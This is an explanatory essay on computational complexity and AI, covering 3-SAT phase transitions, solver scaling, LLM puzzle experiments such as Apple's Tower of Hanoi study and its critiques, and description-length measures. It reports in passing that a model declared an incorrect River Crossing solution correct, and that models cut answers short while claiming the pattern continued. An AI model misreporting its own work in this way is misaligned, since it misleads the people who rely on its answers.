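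The earlier peak in difficulty came from the solver. Vandegriend and Culberson (2011), in *The Gn,m Phase Transition is Not Hard for the Hamiltonian Cycle Problem*, used a solver that rules out more links before and during the search. It easily solved every random network they tried, with 100 to 1,500 points. The problem is still NP-complete, and they found hard instances in more regular networks based on knight's tours in chess.

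The other half of the conjecture also fails. 2-SAT, in which each condition has two parts, is in P, yet mathematicians have proved that random 2-SAT formulas change abruptly from solvable to unsolvable when the ratio of conditions to variables passes 1. A sudden change in solvability therefore does not by itself show that a problem is hard.

The 3-SAT peak has held up better. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), which also tests language models on such formulas, finds it near a ratio of 4.26 with a modern type of solver. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that random formulas at any fixed ratio almost never have a short resolution proof that they are unsolvable. Resolution is a rule of logic that combines two conditions into a new one. Standard solvers in effect construct such proofs, so above the transition they need exponential time on nearly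 every large formula, though a solver that reasoned in some other way might not.

Running time also depends heavily on whether the solver has to prove that no solution exists. Cook and Mitchell describe the standard solvers as hopelessly slow on many formulas near the peak that have much more than 400 variables. WalkSAT starts from a random assignment and keeps changing variables in unsatisfied conditions. It can never show that a formula has no solution, but it solved about half of the 2,000-variable formulas it was given, in about an hour each. Only about half of such formulas have a solution, so WalkSAT probably solved most of those that do.

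The pattern can disappear when the formulas come from a different source. *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances* finds that random formulas with exactly one solution keep getting harder as the ratio falls. Crawford and Auton also warn against using the figure of 4.27 to judge formulas from scheduling or other practical work.

Solvers can handle practical formulas far larger than the random ones that defeat them. Kautz and Selman reported in 2003 that engineers routinely used satisfiability solvers to check hardware designs, on problems with up to a million variables. Designs have regularities that solvers can exploit, whereas random formulas have almost none. Crawford and Auton suggest that random formulas represent what remains of a real problem after a solver has exploited all of the problem's structure. That is a reason to study random formulas, but an engineer can't tell from it how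 much will remain in a particular design.

### Fitting growth curves to running times

For many problems, researchers want to know how quickly the effort grows with size. Hoos and Stützle (2014), in *On the Empirical Scaling of Run-time for Finding Optimal Solutions*, studied Concorde, then the best program for finding a shortest travelling salesman tour and proving that no shorter one exists. They placed cities at random in a square and generated 1,000 instances of each size from 500 to 1,500 cities, in steps of 100. Then they fitted three curves to the median running times:

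- polynomial: proportional to *n*<sup>3.78</sup>
- exponential: proportional to 1.00311<sup>*n*</sup>
- root-exponential: proportional to 1.24194<sup>√*n*</sup>, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any ordinary exponential

All three came fairly close to the data they were fitted to. The real test was to predict the times for instances up to three times larger. Times are in seconds:

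| Cities | Polynomial | Exponential | Root-exponential | Measured median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,710 | 4,447 | 3,394 | 3,401 |
| 3,000 | 12,561 | 99,372 | 29,958 | 30,024 |
| 4,500 | 58,230 | 10,498,497 | 431,401 | 344,131 |

For 4,500 cities, the exponential curve predicted about four months, the polynomial curve 16 hours and the root-exponential curve five days. The measured median was four days. An earlier book by Concorde's developers had described the growth as exponential, based on a graph. Hoos and Stützle's test rejects both simple exponential and polynomial growth over this range.

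Size was still a poor predictor of how long a single instance would take. Among instances with the same number of cities, one at the 90th percentile of running time took about 20 times as long as one at the 10th.

The root-exponential curve also agreed well with 29 instances from a standard collection, many of them based on practical applications. It predicts well at three times the fitted size, but it cannot be trusted at much larger sizes. Extended to 24,978 cities, it gives a running time of about five million years, but solving the Swedish instance of that size took about 85 years of computing. The researchers put special effort into that one instance, and Swedish towns are not scattered at random, so the comparison doesn't show which assumption failed.

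In *Empirical Scaling Analyzer*, Pushak, Mu and Hoos turned this method into a program that anyone can use on their own running times. They point out that such a test can reject a curve but cannot prove that one is correct. Infinitely many curves, including some polynomials, pass close to any finite set of measurements. The curve also describes only Concorde, so it is not a lower bound for the problem, and more data would not change that.

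Their article includes a few running times for EAX, a program that searches for short tours without proving that they are the shortest. On three instances with 4,500 cities, EAX took between 3 and 41 minutes, compared with Concorde's median of four days. The two programs may have run on different machines, but Concorde apparently spends most of its time on the proof, which a delivery company doesn't need.

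### Planning benchmarks

The distinction between finding a solution and finding the best one matters just as much in planning. In 2003 Malte Helmert analysed the test problems from the first two international planning competitions, which researchers used to compare planning programs. Many involved transport. In one, Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Finding some plan is easy because the vehicles can deliver the packages one at a time, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard because a good plan combines deliveries, and there are many ways to combine them.

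Some benchmarks were hard even when the plan did not have to be the shortest. In Mystery, vehicles have limited fuel and space, so one wasteful trip can make the goal unreachable. Deciding whether any plan exists is NP-hard in Mystery and also in FreeCell, a card game. This fits Bylander's finding that planning is easy when actions cannot undo progress.

A benchmark can be NP-hard even if the instances used in a competition are easy. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a planner by Jussi Rintanen that translates planning problems into satisfiability formulas. One problem, about satellites, became a formula with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions, and the planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds without backtracking. Success on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a program can handle hard planning problems, and the benchmark's NP-hardness does little to make that success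 more impressive.

### Whether the same instances are hard for people

Juan Pablo Franco, Nitin Yadav, Peter Bossaerts and Carsten Murawski tested whether the properties that make an instance hard for solvers also make it hard for people. In an experiment published in 2021, they asked volunteers to solve instances of Knapsack, the bag-packing problem behind the Visual Match proofs. Random Knapsack instances have a transition like that of 3-SAT. The answer is nearly always yes when the target value is low for the weight allowed, and nearly always no when it is high.

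People made more mistakes and spent longer on instances near the transition. A later study by the same group found that similar measures also predicted people's time and accuracy on travelling salesman and 3-SAT questions. The measures are calculated from the instances alone, without assumptions about how people search, so the results are good evidence that something in the instances makes them hard for both solvers and people.

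These results are not evidence that people struggle because the problems are NP-complete. The instances had to be small enough for a person to attempt, and a computer could check every possibility in them almost instantly. At that size, how fast the effort grows hardly matters. A simpler explanation, which could also apply to a problem in P, is that neither answer is obvious near the transition, so people have to compare many selections that almost work.

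### Approximation and other ways around hardness

Branwen's essay uses facts like these to argue that complexity results put no useful limit on what AI can achieve. Besides accepting approximate answers, an AI system can solve a different problem that serves the same purpose, or use faster hardware and better-written programs, which complexity theory does not take into account.

Faster hardware helps little with a method that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, but the running time of real solvers often grows much more slowly. Near the 3-SAT difficulty peak, the running time of Crawford and Auton's solver doubled with every 19.5 variables, so a computer a million times faster could handle about 390 more variables in the same time. That more than doubles the 300 variables they reached in 1996. Branwen also argues that a small advantage can be enough in a competition. He calculates from chess ratings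 that a 2016 program would score 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* replies that everyday tasks such as packing, scheduling and running errands are NP-hard, and that the computing time needed for a "good enough" answer can grow exponentially as the standard rises. Its example of eight errands doesn't support this, because eight stops have only 40,320 possible orders, which a phone could check in a moment. But the point about rising standards is correct, and theorists have proved it for several problems.

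When the costs in the travelling salesman problem can be any numbers, no fast method can guarantee a tour within a fixed factor of the cheapest, however large the factor, unless P equals NP. Deciding whether a road network has a circuit that visits each town once is NP-complete. With 100 towns, this question can be turned into a travelling salesman problem by making travel between two towns cost 1 if a road joins them directly and 1,000,000 if none does. If the circuit exists, the cheapest tour costs 100. Otherwise every tour costs more than a million. A method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the cheapest tour would return one costing at most 100,000 in the first case, so its result would show whether the circuit exists. The same argument works for any other fixed factor if the million is replaced with a large enough number.

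This trick doesn't work with distances on a map, because a direct trip is never longer than a detour through other towns. A polynomial-time method can come within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour on a map, though Hoos and Stützle note that its running time rises exponentially as that percentage shrinks. 3-SAT is harder to approximate. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average, and Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee noticeably more, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once.

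These theorems also cover only the worst case, so Branwen can reply that real instances are usually easier, but that reply needs evidence for each task. It is convincing for delivery routes, where people have measured how close the solutions come to the best possible, but not for factoring the large numbers used in cryptography. People choose those numbers to be hard to factor, and a nearly correct factor is useless.

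Even then, the attacker's real problem may be easier, because reading the messages may not require factoring. Branwen lists ways the US National Security Agency obtained encrypted information without a mathematical breakthrough, such as intercepting computers in the post, planting faults in software and demanding keys by court order.

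## Puzzle experiments in which difficulty is adjusted

Researchers can test language models much as they test 3-SAT solvers. They keep the rules of a puzzle fixed, change its size or how tight its constraints are, and record how often a model succeeds. The most relevant models here are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. Both the working and the answer consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

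### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple published the best-known experiment of this kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- *Tower of Hanoi*, the disc-moving puzzle whose shortest plan doubles in length with each extra disc.
- *Checker Jumping*. Red pieces start on the left of a row and blue pieces on the right, with one empty square between them. Pieces only move forward, by sliding into the empty square or jumping over one piece of the other colour, until the two sides have swapped places.
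- *River Crossing*. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds two or three people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- *Blocks World*. The player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

The experiments tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each size of each puzzle 25 times, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible.

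All the models succeeded on small puzzles and failed completely on large ones. These are sizes at which accuracy reached zero or close to it:

| Puzzle | Size *n* | Moves needed | Size at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | discs | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 | Claude 8, DeepSeek-R1 9 |
| Checker Jumping | pieces of each colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | DeepSeek-R1 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor-agent pairs | 11 when *n* = 3 | most models 3 |
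| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to *n* | DeepSeek-R1 30 |

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds scored zero.

The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less as accuracy approached zero, even though most answers were far below the token limit. This decline was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a fundamental limit on how well such models can use extra computation.

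The models still failed at about the same sizes when the prompt included a method for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. This is striking for Tower of Hanoi, where the method determines every move. The Checker Jumping result is less striking because the method in that prompt was to try each possible move and back up after a dead end, so the model still had to search.

### How much computation the puzzles need

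The number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and could go wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles for models to learn from. They add that computational complexity alone does not show which problem will be harder for a language model, and they mainly compare different sizes of the same puzzle.

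The models failed at puzzle sizes where a conventional program can check every possible position in a fraction of a second. Tower of Hanoi with eight discs has 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 positions, Checker Jumping with four pieces of each colour has 630, and River Crossing with three pairs has at most 128, including unsafe ones. The failures are therefore evidence about the language models of early 2025 and do little to show that the puzzles are computationally complex.

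Another reason growth rates matter little here is that each puzzle has one standard starting position at each size, so the 25 samples are repeated attempts at the same question. The proof that finding the shortest plan with blocks is NP-hard covers arbitrary arrangements, but Apple's version always starts with two stacks in alphabetical order and interleaves them in a regular pattern.

### Lawsen's comment and the revised paper

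*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment dated 10 June 2025, attributes the collapse mostly to the design of the experiment. Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Apple's group later revised its paper and answered several of the criticisms.

The clearest criticism concerns River Crossing. The original experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, but models received a zero for failing to solve them. In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these sizes, explaining that six pairs need a boat for four and that this changes the structure of the puzzle. They don't say outright that the original puzzles were impossible. Their main finding for River Crossing still holds, because most models already failed the solvable puzzle with three pairs.

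Lawsen also argues that some answers were too long to write down. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens, within the limit of 64,000, but 13 discs would take about 82,000. The revised paper leaves out everything above 12 discs. But the models failed at eight or nine discs, where a solution takes only a few thousand tokens, which Lawsen accepts is well below the limit. He suggests that the models cut these answers short, and cites another user's test in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

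Stopping early would explain why a list of moves is incomplete, but not why it contains an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 with eight discs, which take 255 moves, and within the first hundred moves with ten discs, which take 1,023. Many answers therefore went wrong long before length became a problem.

Lawsen then asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs, instead of listing every move themselves. They did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

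Apple's group replies that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably occur in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. The two experiments measure different abilities. Writing the program means producing a short description of the solution, perhaps from memory, while listing the moves means applying such a description hundreds of times without error. For most practical purposes the program is enough, since a computer can run it.

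Lawsen's last objection is to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. Tower of Hanoi has a very long solution in which each move is easy to work out, whereas Blocks World has short solutions but many possible moves to choose from. According to Lawsen, the original prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves even though the simulator accepted any valid sequence, so a model that followed its instructions may have attempted a harder problem than the one it was marked on. The revised paper's prompt asks only for "the sequence of moves".

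### Small errors over many steps

Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of difficulty for the reason Lawsen gives, but a good one of how errors accumulate. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, regardless of the size of the puzzle, and never corrects a mistake. It solves a puzzle with *n* discs with probability

*P*(*n*) = *p*<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1</sup>.

| Discs | Moves | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 | *p* = 0.99999 |
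|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.9997 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.00003 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 10<sup>−143</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 0.72 |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves the 10-disc puzzle about one time in three and the 15-disc puzzle essentially never. If it gets each move right 99.999% of the time, it solves the 15-disc puzzle nearly three times in four.

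The formula also explains why the failure looks sudden. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of success. If that probability starts at 0.90, it falls to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.18, 0.03 and 0.001 with each added disc. The model's reliability at each move stays the same throughout, even though the drop looks like an abrupt loss of ability on a graph.

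DeepSeek-R1's results fit this well. It solved the eight-disc puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.993. With the same *p*, it would solve the nine-disc puzzle about 3% of the time, so all 25 attempts would fail roughly 40% of the time. (A score of 18.2% isn't possible with exactly 25 answers, but Apple's group filtered out answers in the wrong format, so the number behind each score may vary.) The position of the first errors also suggests an error rate of very roughly one in a hundred.

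Apple's group tested a related explanation. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, which could cause occasional slips in a long answer. The group ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off, and it still failed, at eight discs instead of nine. This shows that randomness is not the main cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because a model can make mistakes without it. With the randomness off, the model also gives essentially the same answer every time, so its score at each size can only be close to 0% or 100%, and any drop must be sudden.

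Other results contradict a constant error rate. Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If *p* were constant, the number of discs would not affect when the first error came. The formula also doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning as they approached the collapse.

River Crossing is the strongest counterexample. For a model to solve an 11-move puzzle only 4% of the time, *p* would have to be about 0.75, an error rate of about 25% per move. Something about each move must be hard for the model. In one transcript, on a puzzle with only two pairs, Claude rejects legal moves as violations, overlooks a real violation at the third move, and then declares its solution correct. So the collapse on Tower of Hanoi may come from rare slips in a long routine, while the collapse on River Crossing comes from frequent failures to apply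 the rules.

### A million moves without an error

If the collapse happens because uncorrected errors accumulate, correcting them along the way should postpone it. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). They divided a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs into single moves, made separate calls to a language model for each move, and chose the move by a vote among the answers. They completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

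Some arithmetic shows why voting is so effective. Suppose each call is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent. One call per move would have practically no chance of finishing a million moves. With nine calls per move and a majority vote, a move goes wrong only if at least five calls are wrong, which happens about 12 times in a billion. The chance of completing all the moves without an error is then nearly 99%. (Meyerson and colleagues used a different voting rule, but it works for the same reason.)

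This calculation requires the calls to make errors independently. If most calls make the same mistake about a position, they will outvote the correct answer. The task also has to divide into steps that a model can get right more often than not. Tower of Hanoi is ideal because a short rule determines every move, so a model given the rule and the current position has almost nothing to plan. The smallest disc goes to the next peg in a fixed direction on odd-numbered moves, and on even-numbered moves the model makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

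The result shows that the solution's length was not what made Tower of Hanoi impossible for language models. It doesn't show that the same approach would work for 3-SAT near the difficulty peak, where no simple rule identifies the right value for the next variable.

### 3-SAT, where length and difficulty come apart

In Apple's puzzles, larger sizes also have longer solutions, so it is hard to tell whether size or solution length causes the failures. Random 3-SAT formulas separate length from difficulty. With ten variables, a formula near the difficulty peak has about 43 conditions, and a formula with 100 conditions is usually easier for a solver.

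Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, gave such formulas to language models, either as lists of numbers or as a problem about ordering food. In the food version, each dish is a variable and each person's preferences are a condition. Ada, for example, likes pie and dislikes burgers and ravioli, so she is satisfied if the group orders pie, or leaves out burgers, or leaves out ravioli. The model has to choose dishes that satisfy everyone or report that no choice does.

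GPT-4 did well on formulas far from the peak in difficulty, but found the right answer only about 10% of the time near it. Most other models' accuracy did not rise again at high ratios of clauses to variables. Hazra and colleagues concluded that language models could not do the reasoning that 3-SAT requires.

A year later, the same group repeated the test with newer models in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025). The accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 still fell to about 10% near the peak, but DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate there than the other models were on the easy formulas. Since the formulas were as hard as before, the improvement came from the model, and the group now described reasoning models of this type as a possible "step-change in reasoning abilities".

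Hazra and colleagues argue that the inherent hardness of a formula explains the models' failures better than its size does. The drop near the peak, followed by a recovery on longer formulas, is good evidence against an explanation based on length alone. But a model that guessed well would produce the same pattern. With ten variables there are 1,024 possible assignments. Averages for random formulas show how far guessing can go:

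| Conditions per variable | Conditions | Average number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 71 |
| 4.3 | 43 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.002 |

At a ratio of 2, a random assignment works about 7% of the time, and setting each variable to the value that satisfies more of the conditions it appears in works far more often. At a ratio of 10, "no solution" is almost always the right answer. Neither shortcut helps near the peak. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may treat a long list of conditions as a sign that there is no solution.

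Most of the models appear to have relied on shortcuts of this kind. Among formulas that had a solution, these models did better the more solutions there were, as a guesser would, whereas DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number. DeepSeek-R1's written working resembled a standard solver's search, including backing up after a contradiction. It also grew longer on the hard formulas, unlike that of the models in Apple's puzzles as they approached collapse. DeepSeek-R1's errors were often simple ones, such as overlooking one condition out of 48, treating a variable as still set after backing up, or giving up before trying every branch.

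Several results are hard to reconcile with the idea that NP-completeness caused the difficulty. The ordinary models also did worse near the transition in 2-SAT, which is in P, though DeepSeek-R1 was nearly perfect on it. DeepSeek-R1's search was less orderly when the formula was about food than when it was a list of numbers, though the logical problem was the same. None of the formulas had more than ten variables, so a conventional program could have checked every assignment, of which there were at most 1,024.

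Problems at the peak are still useful for testing a model, because they are hard to solve without some kind of search. In that respect these experiments are better designed than Apple's. But they mainly show whether a model is searching or guessing, and they are too small to show how the computation needed for the search grows.

### Nine puzzles and newer models

The thresholds from 2025 were soon out of date. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used Apple's puzzles except Blocks World, and added satisfiability, graph colouring, Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, measuring water with two jugs, and sums in which letters stand for digits. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty.

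GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. On satisfiability, most models failed from level 3 onwards, while GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to 6. The average success rate fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4. But the models ranked differently on different puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 of Tower of Hanoi, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 of Rubik's Cube.

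There are reasons to treat these figures with caution. The paper lists parameter counts for models whose developers have not published them, such as 1.8 trillion for GPT-5 Pro. The program that checks Checker Jumping, as printed, lets a piece jump over another of its own colour, which the rules forbid. The levels are supposed to be comparable between puzzles, but all six models solved the first three levels of Rubik's Cube and only two solved even the first level of Sudoku. The required format for Sudoku, a string of exactly 81 characters, may explain some of the failures, since any answer that the checking program could not read counted as one.

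Utsho and colleagues expect a model that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually as puzzles get harder, and a model that relies on rules of thumb to fail abruptly. They found abrupt failures and concluded that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb. The constant-error formula undermines this test, because a model that follows the correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi but makes an error once in a thousand moves will also fail abruptly. They use the formula themselves to explain why success collapses on long puzzles.

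Their definition of the collapse point has a similar weakness. They place it where accuracy falls most steeply, but even a gently falling curve has a steepest point. To tell slips from a flawed method, an experimenter needs to examine individual moves. If slips are the cause, the error rate per move should stay about the same as the puzzle grows, and voting on each move should remove most of the errors. If the method is flawed, the same wrong moves should recur in the same positions, and voting would not remove them.

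## Description length as a measure of conceptual complexity

The rules of Tower of Hanoi fit in a few sentences, so a model that fails at it does not fail for lack of ideas. When people call vision or common sense complex, however, they often mean that a machine would need a great many ideas to do the task at all. Description length makes this claim precise by counting the bits in a program that contains everything the machine needs. "This problem needs many ideas" then becomes "every program that does this task to a given standard is longer than *L* bits", for some large *L*.

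Anyone who makes such a claim has to say how well the program must perform, how long it may run and what it can use without adding to its length, such as a set of labelled photographs. The choice of programming language can also change the program's length by a constant, as with instance complexity.

Finding a program gives only an upper bound on the description length of its output, because a shorter program may exist. Suppose a file contains a million digits of pi. Storing them one by one takes about 3.3 million bits, and ordinary compression software would not get below that. Yet a program of a few hundred characters can print the whole file. Trying every shorter program doesn't reliably identify the shortest one, because some would still be running after a year, and no general method can determine whether they will ever stop.

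### Chaitin's theorem

In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that this difficulty is unavoidable. For any consistent formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check), there is a number *L* such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has Kolmogorov complexity greater than *L*.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the system proves that some particular string has a complexity above one million bits.
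2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length, stops at the first one that proves this about any string, and prints that string.
3. The program needs only a proof checker, a search loop and the number one million. Suppose that comes to 5,000 bits.
4. A 5,000-bit program has now printed a string that supposedly no program of up to a million bits can print.

Running the short program would refute the claim in step 1, so a consistent system cannot prove it. Replacing the million with a billion adds only a few bits to the program, so the limit is not far above the length of the proof checker. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

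Most long strings are complex. There are so few short programs that less than 0.1% of million-bit strings can be shortened by more than ten bits. Mathematicians can prove this about strings in general, but not that any particular long string is complex.

The argument also works for a task given as a list of questions with their correct answers. If the system proved that every program that answers the list correctly is longer than a million bits, a short program could search for that proof, find the list in it and read off the answers, contradicting the proof. If programs must finish within a time limit, a minimum length can in principle be proved by running every shorter program until the limit and checking that none succeeds. In practice, ruling out all programs of up to 300 bits would mean running more than 10<sup>90</sup> of them.

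### Predictors that learn every simple sequence

Proofs are possible for broader abilities. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess each symbol before they see it. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. Legg proves that any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have complexity of at least about *n*, even if it has unlimited time and data.

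The reason is that for every predictor, there is a sequence whose every symbol it guesses wrong. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at first and then repeats the last symbol. It gets every symbol of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... wrong. For any other predictor, a program only slightly longer than the predictor can run it and output the opposite of each guess. So if the predictor were much shorter than *n* bits, that program's output would be one of the sequences the predictor was supposed to learn.

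Some predictors of roughly *n* bits learn all these sequences. But Legg shows that, for *n* above a certain limit, a formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor does so. If it could, a short program could search for such a proof and print the predictor, which has to be long, as in Chaitin's proof. Legg estimates the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and language.

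The theorem implies little about any single problem, because it is about predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A short predictor can learn any sequence that repeats a block of symbols forever, even if the block is extremely complex. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program generates the first *n* symbols in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for all sufficiently large *n*. Only sequences that take longer than this to generate can require a long predictor, and there is no reason to think that speech or photographs are among them.

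This short predictor is useless in practice, however, because it runs every program of up to *n* bits before each guess. Legg acknowledges that a realistic theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, which makes the analysis much harder.

### What counts as the description of an image classifier

AlexNet, the network that learned to classify ImageNet in 2012, had about 60 million weights and was trained with short code on 1.2 million labelled images. Its description length depends on which of these the definition includes.

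The lengths below assume 32 bits per weight, 100 kilobytes of code and about ten bits per label, since there were 1,000 categories:

| Definition | What counts | Upper bound in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the trained network | The weights and a short program to run them | 1.9 billion |
| Complexity given the images and labels | The training code | 800,000 |
| Complexity given the images only | The training code and the labels | 13 million |
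| Complexity of the task | The shortest program that classifies as well | 1.9 billion |

The complexity of a network given the data is the length of the shortest program that produces the network when it receives the data as input. The program must include any random seed it uses, so that it always produces the same weights.

Someone who already has the images can reconstruct all 60 million weights from the code and the labels, which together take up 13 million bits. So the weights contain at most 13 million bits of information beyond what comes from the images, although storing them takes about 150 times as many.

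People can therefore agree on all the facts about AlexNet and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it required many ideas. A small team solved much of the problem with a short program, but the trained network takes up hundreds of megabytes. The training code is the relevant description if "many ideas" means ideas that engineers had to think of, but the data also count if it means everything the machine had to learn. The images alone take about 1.9 trillion bits uncompressed, at 256 by 256 pixels, though most of that is detail irrelevant to classification.

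### Measured description lengths

Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured such lengths in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* for two smaller collections, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small pictures in ten categories). They imagined a sender who has the images and labels and a receiver who has only the images, and calculated how many bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every label.

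In their best method, called prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with the same training code. The sender transmits a first batch of labels, both sides train a network on them, and they use the network's predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. A label to which the network assigned probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is 3.3 bits at 10%, 1 bit at 50% and about 0.015 bits at 99%. At the end the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network without having been sent any weights.

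These are the totals in thousands of bits:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Send the labels without a network | 199 | 166 |
| Send the weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Send weights compressed for storage | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential coding | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The networks used for the last row classified 99.5% of new digits and 93.3% of new pictures correctly. For CIFAR-10, sending the weights would take over 9,000 times as many bits as the prequential code, which covers both the labels and the network. The number of weights is therefore very poor evidence that a problem is conceptually complex.

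Blier and Ollivier also discuss networks trained on random labels. Such a network can memorise every label in its training set, but no method can compress random labels much.

A prequential code length depends on the training method as well as the problem. When Blier and Ollivier trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 without two standard techniques, one of which adds altered copies of the pictures, the code was longer. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the length as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm.

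The total also combines the bits needed to describe the network with the bits needed to describe the labels. Blier and Ollivier suggested isolating the network's share by subtracting the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver that already had the final network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that this was a heuristic, since the sender encodes only the labels, not the weights. They prove that, on average, the difference is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, provided the network fits its training data almost perfectly and the code for the weights suits the training method.

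All these measurements are upper bounds. They can show that a problem is simpler than it looked, as they did for these pictures, but a large figure might only mean that nobody has found a better method.

### Structure that a limited observer can find

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which can make it misleading for engineers. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a hypothetical program that simulates the evolution of 10<sup>44</sup> organisms and prints the one with the highest score. However intricate that organism is, its Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of the program, even though nobody has enough computing power to run it.

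Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity that takes the limit on computing into account. Consider all programs *P* that assign probabilities to the data *X* and finish within a time limit *T*. Choose the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. The epiplexity is the length of the chosen program. The second term measures what still looks random to an observer with that much time.

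One of their experiments uses cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells that change by a fixed rule about their neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result and had little more to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the result was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity. The programs that generate the data are almost equally short for all three rules, so Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes them.

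The measure also explains why AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone, stores megabytes of weights despite its low Kolmogorov complexity. That complexity is low because the rules and learning method are short, but someone without enough computing power to repeat the training needs the weights, or some other long program, to play as well. For image classification, a version of epiplexity counts only the program that predicts labels from images, not the information needed to generate the images.

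This measure is closer than Kolmogorov complexity to what people mean when they say that a task requires a lot of knowledge. But its value depends on the time limit and usually rises with the amount of data. The easiest way to estimate it is to add up how far the prediction error exceeds its final value throughout training. Finzi and colleagues consider this estimate useful but not rigorous, and it is typically several times higher than their stricter estimate.

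They can also prove very little about high epiplexity. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log *n* for some sources of *n*-bit data. For a million bits, log₂ *n* is only about 20, and the proof doesn't identify any such source.

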